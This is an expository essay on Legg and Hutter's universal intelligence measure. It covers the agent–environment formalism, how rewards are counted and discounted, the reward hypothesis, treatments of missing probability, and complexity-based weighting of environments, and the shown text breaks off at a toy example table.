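# Universal measures of intelligence for agents across environments

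## The agents, environments and histories that a universal measure needs

A universal measure of intelligence scores an agent by the reward it earns across a very wide class of environments. The agent can be a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model, and only its actions and the reward they bring count towards the score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the best-known measure of this kind, written Υ (upsilon).

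Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists, among them Alfred Binet and David Wechsler, whose tests shaped the modern IQ test. These definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something outside itself. They also mention success or profit, which presupposes a goal, and learning or adapting, which would be pointless for someone who already knew the surroundings completely. From these definitions Legg and Hutter drew an informal one, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other definitions, including one that 52 experts signed, list capacities such as planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter deliberately left such lists out because they considered intelligence the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and thought a machine may have useful ones that no human shares.

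An IQ score gives a person's place within a group of people. It was originally a child's mental age divided by true age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Such a relative score does not suit machines, because some outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the distribution, so the score of an unchanged program would fall year after year. There is also no obvious population that includes a chess engine, a fly and a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute number, one that does not depend on which other agents exist.

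### Actions, percepts and histories

A universal measure needs a common format for every possible task. In Legg and Hutter's format, the agent and environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends an action from a finite set such as {left, right, up, down}. The environment sends a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1, and the observation is everything else the agent perceives. One toy example has three percepts: (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). The sets of actions and percepts can be extremely large, but they are finite because, as Legg and Hutter (2006) argued in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent should not take in or give out unlimited information in one step.

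The history is the full record so far: o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on, where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. An agent, or policy, is a rule π that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule μ that does the same for the next percept. Multiplying the two rules step by step gives the probability of any history. For two rounds it is

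μ(o₁r₁) × π(a₁ | o₁r₁) × μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂).

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same product, except that the agent moves first. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the total reward that the agent can expect. This expected total, after any discounting of later rewards, is the agent's value V in that environment, and it is the only thing about the pair that a universal measure uses.

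This setup doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so the agent could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions drive motors and send data over a network, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a supervisor or a built-in module. Dividing time into steps is a minor simplification even for a robot, since its electronics run in steps anyway. A more serious simplification is that the agent stands outside the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike accepts this for chess or Go but points out that it is often false elsewhere, since a real machine is part of the world it acts in.

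### How the goal enters through the reward

To achieve a goal, an agent has to find out what the goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain it in words, but that assumes the agent understands language. Legg and Hutter instead reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but its goal is still flexible because the environment determines what earns the reward, whether that is winning a game or solving a puzzle. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, turns a video game into an environment this way: the actions are button presses, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in the score.

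The goal is thus part of the environment, so two environments that look identical but reward different things are different tests. This is convenient, but an agent that earns little reward may be bad at the task or may not have worked out what the task is, and the score does not distinguish between the two. It is also odd for an environment to give out rewards. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2006 that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the world's state, as pain is for someone who touches a hot object, and that the most accurate model would have a goal system separate from both agent and environment. They made the goal system part of the environment because a perfect agent that controlled it would give itself the maximum reward for ever.

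Some agents may also care about things that no outside reward signal tracks. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) addresses this by assigning a utility to the whole history. For measurement, though, a reward that the tester controls has the advantage of giving every agent the same goal.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate the format with a small game. In each round two 50-cent coins go up in the air, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. For fair coins, μ looks like this:

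| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, pays $1 | 1/2, pays $0 | 1/4, pays $0 | $0.25 |
| 1 | 1/4, pays $0 | 1/2, pays $1 | 1/4, pays $0 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4, pays $0 | 1/2, pays $0 | 1/4, pays $1 | $0.25 |

(The formula in the 2007 paper gives each losing outcome the whole chance of losing, so its entries for a single guess add up to more than 1. The table splits that chance between the outcomes.)

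The policy "always guess 1" gives action 1 probability 1 after every history. It earns 50 cents a round on average, compared with 33 cents for random guessing. No policy does better, because past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one.

Now suppose the coins are biased, each landing heads with probability p. Two heads then have probability p², and exactly one head has probability 2p(1 − p), so guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.8, a player who always guesses 1 earns 32 cents a round, while one who keeps count and switches to 2 earns close to 64 cents in the long run. With fair coins, the same two players would earn about the same, so we can't tell from the fair game alone which of them can learn.

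Alexander proved a stronger result for the case where the agent and the environment are both deterministic. For any such pair, there is a second agent that takes the same actions in the same order, whatever it perceives. This second agent earns exactly the same reward in that environment, so no single deterministic environment can serve as a measure of intelligence.

### Why a universal measure drops the Markov assumption

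In the Two Coins Game, the next percept depends only on the latest guess, but in most environments it also depends on earlier events. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through reward, classify environments by how much of the past affects the next percept.

| Type of environment | What the next percept depends on |
|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | The latest action |
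| Markov decision process (MDP) | The latest observation and action |
| Partially observable MDP (POMDP) | A hidden state, which depends on the previous state and the latest action |
| General reinforcement learning | Possibly the whole history |

In an MDP, the latest observation contains everything the agent needs for its decision, so researchers call it the state. Most Atari games become MDPs if one combines the last four frames into a single observation. A POMDP also has such a state, but the agent receives only partial information about it. POMDPs usually have finitely many states. Leike notes that without this limit they could represent any environment, because the state could be the entire history.

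A small environment from the 2007 paper shows how reward can depend on history that an MDP leaves out. The agent chooses up or down, observes nothing, and earns a reward whenever its latest action differs from the one before. Alternating always earns the reward. An agent that tracks only the rewards that follow each single action won't discover this, because both up and down are sometimes rewarded. Remembering its previous action would be enough to solve the problem.

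A measure confined to MDPs would thus score agents only in environments where memory is useless once they know the rules. It would also leave out most environments that contain other learning agents, such as a human opponent. A learner's next action depends on its whole history, so an environment that contains one is generally not an MDP. Wyeth and Hutter write that theorists "cannot rely on common simplifying assumptions" for agents meant to succeed across a vast array of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, lists two more assumptions that the universal setting does without: stationarity, meaning that the rules do not change over time, and ergodicity, meaning roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was.

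Engineers have good reasons to keep these assumptions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), most methods rely on some extra structure of this kind. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, showed what can happen without it by describing two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 0 brings full reward forever and action 1 brings none, while in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, so no agent can do well in both. Once traps like this are allowed, no agent is best everywhere, and a universal measure has to specify how much each environment counts.

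### Who moves first, and whether chance is allowed

Authors differ on whether the agent or the environment moves first, and on which of them may act randomly. Legg and Hutter let the environment move first and allow both sides to use chance. Alexander also has the environment move first but makes both sides deterministic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, have the agent move first and make it deterministic, but its environment may be random. Leike's thesis and Kim and Lee also have the agent move first, but allow chance on both sides.

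Whether the agent or the environment moves first makes little difference, since adding a meaningless opening percept or action converts one convention into the other. Whether the environment is deterministic or random matters more. An unexpected percept refutes a hypothesis about a deterministic environment but only makes a hypothesis about a random one less likely. Theorems about deterministic environments also do not always hold for random ones. Alexander's argument about the reciting agent, for example, fails if the environment may be random. If the environment shows a random bit each round and rewards the agent for repeating it, an agent that follows a fixed list of actions can expect no more than half of the available reward.

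### Computable environments and Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter limit the "wide range of environments" to computable ones, whose probabilities a program can calculate. Allowing every possible rule for producing percepts would be broader, but there are uncountably many such rules. Most have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and they would offer little structure to learn from. A computable environment can still behave randomly. For example, no program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but a program can easily give the probability of heads as one half.

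Requiring environments to be computable is a mild restriction. The class is infinite, with no upper limit on complexity, and Leike notes that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable. Genewein and colleagues say it is widely accepted that computers can simulate all physical processes, though they mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may need incomputable physics. No algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing percepts for ever, so Leike and Hutter also include environments that may stop producing them, whose probabilities add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but they regard it mainly as a technical trick.

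Programs also provide a way to say how complicated an environment is. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can imitate all the others if it gets the right program. The theory uses prefix machines, on which no valid program is the beginning of another valid program. The machine can then tell where a program ends, and the numbers 2^(−length), summed over all valid programs, never exceed 1, which makes them usable as weights. On such a machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

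K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A short loop can print a string of a trillion zeros. The number one trillion takes 40 bits to write down, and the loop adds a little more. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The 2006 paper measures the complexity of an environment μ by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The 2007 paper numbers all the environments in a list and uses the complexity of μ's number.

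All this depends on the reference machine U. For any other universal machine U′, some program q makes U′ imitate U, so U′ outputs x when given q followed by the shortest program for x on U. The complexity of x on U′ is therefore at most K(x) plus the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction, with a different q. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all x, a result known as the invariance theorem.

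If q has 1,000 bits, changing the reference machine hardly affects the complexity of a trillion coin tosses. But a shift of up to 1,000 bits is enormous for an environment with a 50-bit program, and the theorem does not limit the size of the constant. Legg and Hutter expected the constant to be small for reasonable machines, though they admitted in 2006 that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents.

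### Definition, comparator and test

No program can compute K for every input. The measure Υ, which sums an agent's values over all computable environments whose total reward stays within 1, weighting each by 2^(−K(μ)), is also incomputable. Legg and Hutter did not see this as fatal, because they were offering a definition of intelligence, which can fix a number even if no one can find it, and not a test that someone could carry out. Their companion paper, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), describes how a test based on Υ would run the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results into one score.

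It seems worth keeping a definition of intelligence separate from the tests for it, even if nobody can apply the definition exactly. The psychologist Edwin Boring made no such distinction when he wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter reply with the case of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check that, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If passing the battery were the definition, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass would count as random. Agents built to do well on a fixed set of tasks pose the same problem. Keeping the definition separate doesn't ensure that any particular sample of environments comes close to the full sum, so researchers have to show this for each test.

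An intelligence comparator determines only which of two agents is more intelligent, without assigning either a number as Υ does. Any numerical measure yields a comparator, but a comparator need not yield a numerical measure, and it may leave some pairs unranked. Alexander studies comparators because the question is simpler and theorems are easier to prove.

The idea of a universal measure began with a comparator. Hutter wrote in 2000 that the best one could expect was a partial or total ordering of systems by intelligence, and he proposed one, the intelligence order relation. It ranks one policy at least as high as another if its expected reward is at least as high after every possible history. The expectation is taken over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. AIXI, the incomputable agent that Hutter introduced in the same paper, ranks highest. He restated the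 relation in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) and stressed that its only free parameter is the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards count.

The condition is demanding, because the relation does not rank two policies if each does better than the other after some history. Υ compares expected reward only from the start of the interaction, so it gives every agent a number and can rank any pair. Legg and Hutter's two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), sketched the measure. The technical report of April 2006 gave the formula and a short defence of it, and the long article of December 2007 added comparisons with human intelligence testing and with other proposals for measuring machine intelligence. Nearly two decades later, Genewein and colleagues use the 2007 score as their formal definition of machine intelligence.

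## Deciding how to count rewards

An agent's value is the total reward it can expect, but that total can be infinite if the interaction never ends. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with two agents that interact with an environment in cycles. Each cycle is one exchange of action and percept. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has 90 and the second has 80 × 0.2 + 20 = 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the first has 900 and the second has 936. Which agent is better therefore depends on when the counting stops, and if it never stops, both totals are infinite.

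### Averages and fixed lifetimes

The simplest rule is to add up rewards over a fixed number of cycles, as practical tests do, but the number is arbitrary. One could instead take the average reward per cycle as the number of cycles grows without limit. The exploring agent then scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. But the average may never settle on a value. If an agent earns 1 for one cycle, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

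*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a worse problem. Suppose action a gives no reward, and action b gives a reward of (k − 1)/k if the agent first takes it in cycle k, and nothing after that. An agent with a known lifetime should wait until its last cycle to take b. An immortal agent can always gain by waiting one cycle longer, so it never takes b and gets no reward. Planning a fixed number of cycles ahead, as chess programs do, doesn't help. An agent that looks two cycles ahead always finds it better to take a now and b in the next cycle, so it puts off b every cycle.

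### Discounting later rewards

The standard solution is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

V = (1/Γ) × E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], with Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

E is the expected value, and dividing by Γ keeps V between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and 0.004 if 100 cycles away. The effective horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still matter, is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 cycles here.

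The steady agent's value is 0.9 for every γ. The exploring agent's value is 0.2 + 0.8γ^80, which is 0.21 for γ = 0.95 and 0.94 for γ = 0.999. The two agents tie at a γ of about 0.9983, a horizon of about 600 cycles, so which agent scores higher depends on γ, just as it would depend on a fixed lifetime. Legg and Hutter rejected geometric discounting for this reason, because they wanted a single definition of intelligence that didn't vary with γ. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

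Geometric discounting has the advantage of being time consistent, meaning an agent has no reason to abandon its earlier plans just because time has passed. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* contrasts it with hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience that lacks this property.

Legg and Hutter considered replacing γ^i with 1/i², which is also time consistent and has no parameter to choose. Its horizon grows with the agent's age, as the nearly identical weights 1/(i(i + 1)), which Hutter uses, show more simply. Those weights add up to 1/k from cycle k onwards and 1/(2k) from cycle 2k onwards, so at cycle k half of the remaining weight lies in the next k cycles. Legg and Hutter find this appealing because people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

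Under these weights, an agent at cycle k that can either earn 0.9 immediately or explore for 80 cycles and then earn 1.0 should explore only if k is above 560. This may be a sensible way to plan over a lifetime, but a measure such as Υ counts rewards from the first cycle. The weight 1/i² then gives the first reward 61% of the total weight and all rewards after cycle 80 less than 1% combined. The exploring agent scores no better than it does with γ = 0.95.

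| How rewards count | Horizon at the start | Steady agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 cycles | 100 cycles | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Average over 1,000 cycles | 1,000 cycles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 20 cycles | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 cycles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1/i² | About 1 cycle, growing with age | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Average in the limit | Unlimited | 0.90 | 1.00 |

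In the long run the choice matters less. Hutter proved that as an agent ages, the limit of its average reward equals the limit of its discounted future reward, provided both limits exist. This holds for any sequence of rewards and any discount whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. But one limit can exist without the other. If an agent earns 1 once, 0 twice, 1 three times, 0 four times and so on, its average reward tends to 1/2. Its geometrically discounted future reward keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, because at the start of a long run nearly all the weight falls on rewards within that run. If the discount's horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, either both limits exist or neither does.

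Discounting is still common in work on universal agents. Kim and Lee use geometric discounting and extend their results to time-consistent discount sequences that decay faster. Their results don't cover 1/i², which decays more slowly.

### Bounding the total reward

Discounting keeps the total finite and also fixes how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter's final choice achieves both without a discount. They admit only reward-summable environments, whose total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does. Value is then simply the expected total:

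V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

This excludes the environment of the two agents and an endless Two Coins Game, because the total reward of an agent that keeps earning a constant positive reward eventually exceeds 1. Discounted versions of both are still allowed, since an environment can multiply the reward in cycle i by a discount factor, as long as the factors add up to no more than 1. The discount is now part of each environment. Υ includes a version of each task for every computable discount, and the weights of the environments determine how much each version counts.

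Legg and Hutter also require a finite set of percepts, so there is a smallest positive reward. Rewards therefore can't keep shrinking, and only finitely many positive ones fit within a total of 1. An environment can get around this by picking one cycle at random in advance, with the discount weights as probabilities, and giving only that cycle's reward. The expected total is the same as with discounting.

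*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, objects that the bound "does not reflect reality" and may leave out something infinitely important. One commenter replied that without a bound, one might end up comparing infinities. Legg and Hutter agree that it would be unreasonable to expect the universe to satisfy such a limit. But in a model with a separate goal system, the bound would apply to that system and not to the universe.

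In his work on intelligence comparators, which covers only deterministic environments, Alexander uses a weaker condition than Legg and Hutter's bound. The total reward must converge to a finite number for every possible agent, but rewards can be negative and totals can exceed 1. This rules out an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but allows one that always gives 0. A video game meets the condition if every playthrough ends, or if the score never falls and has an upper limit.

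Alexander also considered requiring the nth reward to lie between −2^(−n) and 2^(−n). This guarantees convergence but is much more restrictive. The reward for winning a game on move 40 could be at most about a trillionth, whereas in a reward-summable environment it could be 1. He preferred the general condition because it admits more environments.

Requiring each agent's total reward to converge is enough for comparing which of two agents received more in each environment, but it doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum like Υ is finite. For example, suppose an environment gives a reward of k if the agent first presses a button in cycle k, and nothing otherwise. Every agent's total is finite, but there is no upper limit across agents, so an agent's weighted sum over infinitely many such environments could be infinite.

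### Whether one number can express every goal

All these rules assume that a single number per cycle can represent any goal. Richard Sutton called this the reward hypothesis, which states that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when it holds.

They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its distribution over histories of length n is at least as good for every n beyond some point. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* points out, preferences over shorter histories may go back and forth for a long time, provided they eventually settle. The preference must also satisfy four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice:

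- Completeness: for any two distributions, the preference ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

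A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when some utility function u always gives the preferred distribution the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes, u(history after the step) − u(history before it).

This reward may depend on the whole history, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preference also satisfies a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. This axiom requires that putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The preference therefore determines the discount, which can vary from step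 to step.

David Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. In one such task, the agent must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The right action in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in the other.

A universal measure does not need the fifth axiom because rewards in its environments can depend on anything in the history. However, Υ allows no negative rewards, so it cannot directly represent a step that lowers the utility. Adding a fixed bonus in each cycle solves this only if the largest possible drops have a finite sum, since otherwise the bonuses would push the total reward past its bound.

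Some goals that people care about violate the four axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its expected number of accidents below a limit. Plan A meets the limit, and plan B earns more but exceeds it, so the company prefers A. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the company follows its chosen plan or a very safe plan C. If mixing with C brings both options under the limit, the company prefers the mixture with B because it earns more. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a company that prefers A to B to also prefer the mixture with A.

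*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives also violate independence, because they act as minimum requirements. Having several drives would not be a problem by itself, since a fixed formula could combine hunger and thirst into one number. The paper also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that Markov rewards with several components can express more goals than a single number can. Bowling and colleagues accept the proof but reply that the additional goals violate at least one axiom. The mathematics does not settle whether that counts against the goals or the axioms, which is a question about rationality. The accident limit seems a sensible goal, so it's hard to maintain that reward covers everything people mean by a goal.

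### Goals with infinitely large differences

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, objects to using real numbers for rewards. Any positive real number, however small, will exceed any other real number if it is added to itself enough times. This is the Archimedean property, and some goals may not share it. For example, a robotic surgeon might face an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly worse" means at least 0.1 less reward and killing the patient reduces the reward by 100, then after about a thousand procedures the reward would be as low as the reward for killing the patient.

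Real numbers can still rank the outcomes correctly, for example with penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the procedures and 1 for the patient's death. But the gaps shrink towards zero, so the rewards no longer reflect that each step is significant. For readers who doubt the medical example, Alexander offers a mathematical one. There is an endless sequence of theories of arithmetic, each proving the consistency of the one before, and a further theory stronger than all of them. An agent tasked with writing strong theories would need rewards that reflect this order.

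Alexander replies that a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt such a task, even if it may look contrived. A more practical objection is that a very large finite reward could stand in for an infinite one. He answers with an environment that has two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1, while the blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on the presses in between. If a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, blue eventually looks worse, because after the 1,048,576th press the next reward is more than a million presses away. Doubling the reward each time would fix this, but only because the designer already knows the right answer.

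The continuity axiom rules out such goals. If death were infinitely bad, no lesser benefit would justify even a tiny chance of it. Yet people accept a tiny risk of death when they have a general anaesthetic for minor surgery, so the medical example seems weaker than the mathematical one.

Alexander suggests giving agents comparisons instead of numbers, or using number systems with infinite and infinitesimal values. The simplest of these, formal Laurent series, can represent an infinitely bad death but not every order of this kind. The surreal numbers are much more general but very hard to compute with. He adds that intelligence itself may lack the Archimedean property, in which case any real-valued measure, including Υ, would misrepresent some differences between agents.

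### Utility over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter replace rewards with a utility assigned to each complete history. This utility could be a discounted sum of rewards, or the agent's surprise at what it observes, which would motivate it to explore. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough opening part of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist even when the total reward is bounded. Hutter's immortal agent can never receive a total reward above 1, but however long it has waited, its final utility could still be 0 or close to 1.

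The forum post suggests using utility functions for measurement too, by averaging an agent's performance over many of them and giving simpler ones more weight. The agent would still have to find out which utility function applied in a given test. In Υ, the reward signal provides that information.

### Missing probability as death or ignorance

A utility function over histories must handle histories that end early, because some environments may stop producing percepts. After some history, such an environment might assign probability 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.2 unassigned. A rule like this, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, is called a semimeasure.

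Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that the agent's value is the same if death is instead treated as a state where it receives reward 0 forever. Subtracting 1 from every reward usually doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death, because 0 is the best it can get.

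They also proved that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk. All its evidence comes from cycles it has survived. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it doesn't take.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The 0.2 could then belong to any continuation, so a single semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions. They compute a single value for this set with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

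Their "perilous" environment shows the difference. In each cycle t, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and earns a reward equal to the number it chose, weighted by 2^(−t). Each time it chooses 2, the interaction has a one-half chance of ending before the reward arrives. If the ending is treated as death, always choosing 2 has an expected value of 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3, while always choosing 1 has a value of 1. If the ending is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, since the environment has no lower reward, and always choosing 2 has an expected value of 4/3. A third option is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which removes the danger.

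| Treatment of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the two readings then give the same value, so the choice between them doesn't affect Υ, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, the two readings give different values, because the worst continuation adds losses that death would prevent.

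The worst-case value also has a computational advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate it ever more closely from below. This is not generally possible for the value under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a better-justified way to rescale the probabilities.

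## Weighting the environments in the Legg–Hutter measure

Every agent now has a value between 0 and 1 in each reward-summable environment, and a universal measure has to combine infinitely many of these values into one score. Legg and Hutter multiply each value by a weight and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable reward-summable environment μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

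### Why the weights are unequal

Legg and Hutter wanted the class of environments to be as large as possible because they saw flexibility as one of the main differences between people and the AI systems of their time. They wrote that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it. They limited the class to computable environments, which form an infinite list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on because each has a program. A weighted sum requires such a list because positive weights on uncountably many environments cannot have a finite total.

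The weights also can't be equal, because the list of environments is infinite. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, every agent would score zero. The weights therefore have to shrink, which favours simple environments to some extent. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number, so for any weights with a finite sum, nearly all of the total goes to environments below some level of complexity. But this doesn't determine how high that level is or how fast the weights fall.

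To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter looked at the problem from the agent's side. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It can rule out hypotheses that conflict with its history, but many will remain, so it needs another way to choose among them. The usual advice is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests reward people for following it. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, from the rule 2k. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer earns no credit.

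Following Occam's razor can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers yes gets the note, and one who answers no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player would keep saying yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure should reward the choices most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, at least on average. Giving simple environments more weight does this. The game in which yes always wins the note gets more weight than the game with an exception in round 13, because the exception takes extra bits to describe.

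*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify weighting simple environments more heavily. That appeal is also somewhat circular. Agents that favour simple hypotheses get a high Υ because simple environments have more weight in Υ, so their high scores are no evidence that the razor works in the real world. It seems better to read the weights as an assumption about which environments an agent is likely to face.

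Adding up the values also assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another, an assumption that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls commensurability. Someone who thinks that skill at chess and skill at comforting a friend have no common scale will reject any single sum, whatever its weights.

### Complexity and difficulty

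A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that has a rich set of relationships between actions and observations but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but even an agent that does nothing is optimal. They consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

If environments were weighted by difficulty, this one would count as one of the simplest. Legg and Hutter weighted them by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that turn out to have no effect on reward. An agent that ignores those parts may still do perfectly well, but its hypothesis about the environment is wrong.

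The reverse case, a simple environment with only complex good solutions, can't occur if program length measures the complexity of both. A program can contain the rules of the environment and a general procedure that searches for a nearly optimal policy. For a given margin of error, the search procedure adds only a fixed number of bits to the environment's own program. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) includes a proof that nearly optimal behaviour is computable in a known environment that is sure to continue. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, as it would for chess, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. Υ doesn't either, because Legg and Hutter do not consider efficiency part of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

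### From bits to weights

The weight halves with each extra bit because a bit can take two values, so 2^(−K(μ)) is the chance that fair coin tosses spell out the shortest program for μ. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a short proof that such weights never add up to more than 1. For any program of length l, the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program fill an interval of length 2^(−l). On a prefix machine no program is the beginning of another, so these intervals don't overlap, and their total length is at most 1. Since the agent's value in each environment also lies between 0 and 1, so does Υ.

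A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 1 |
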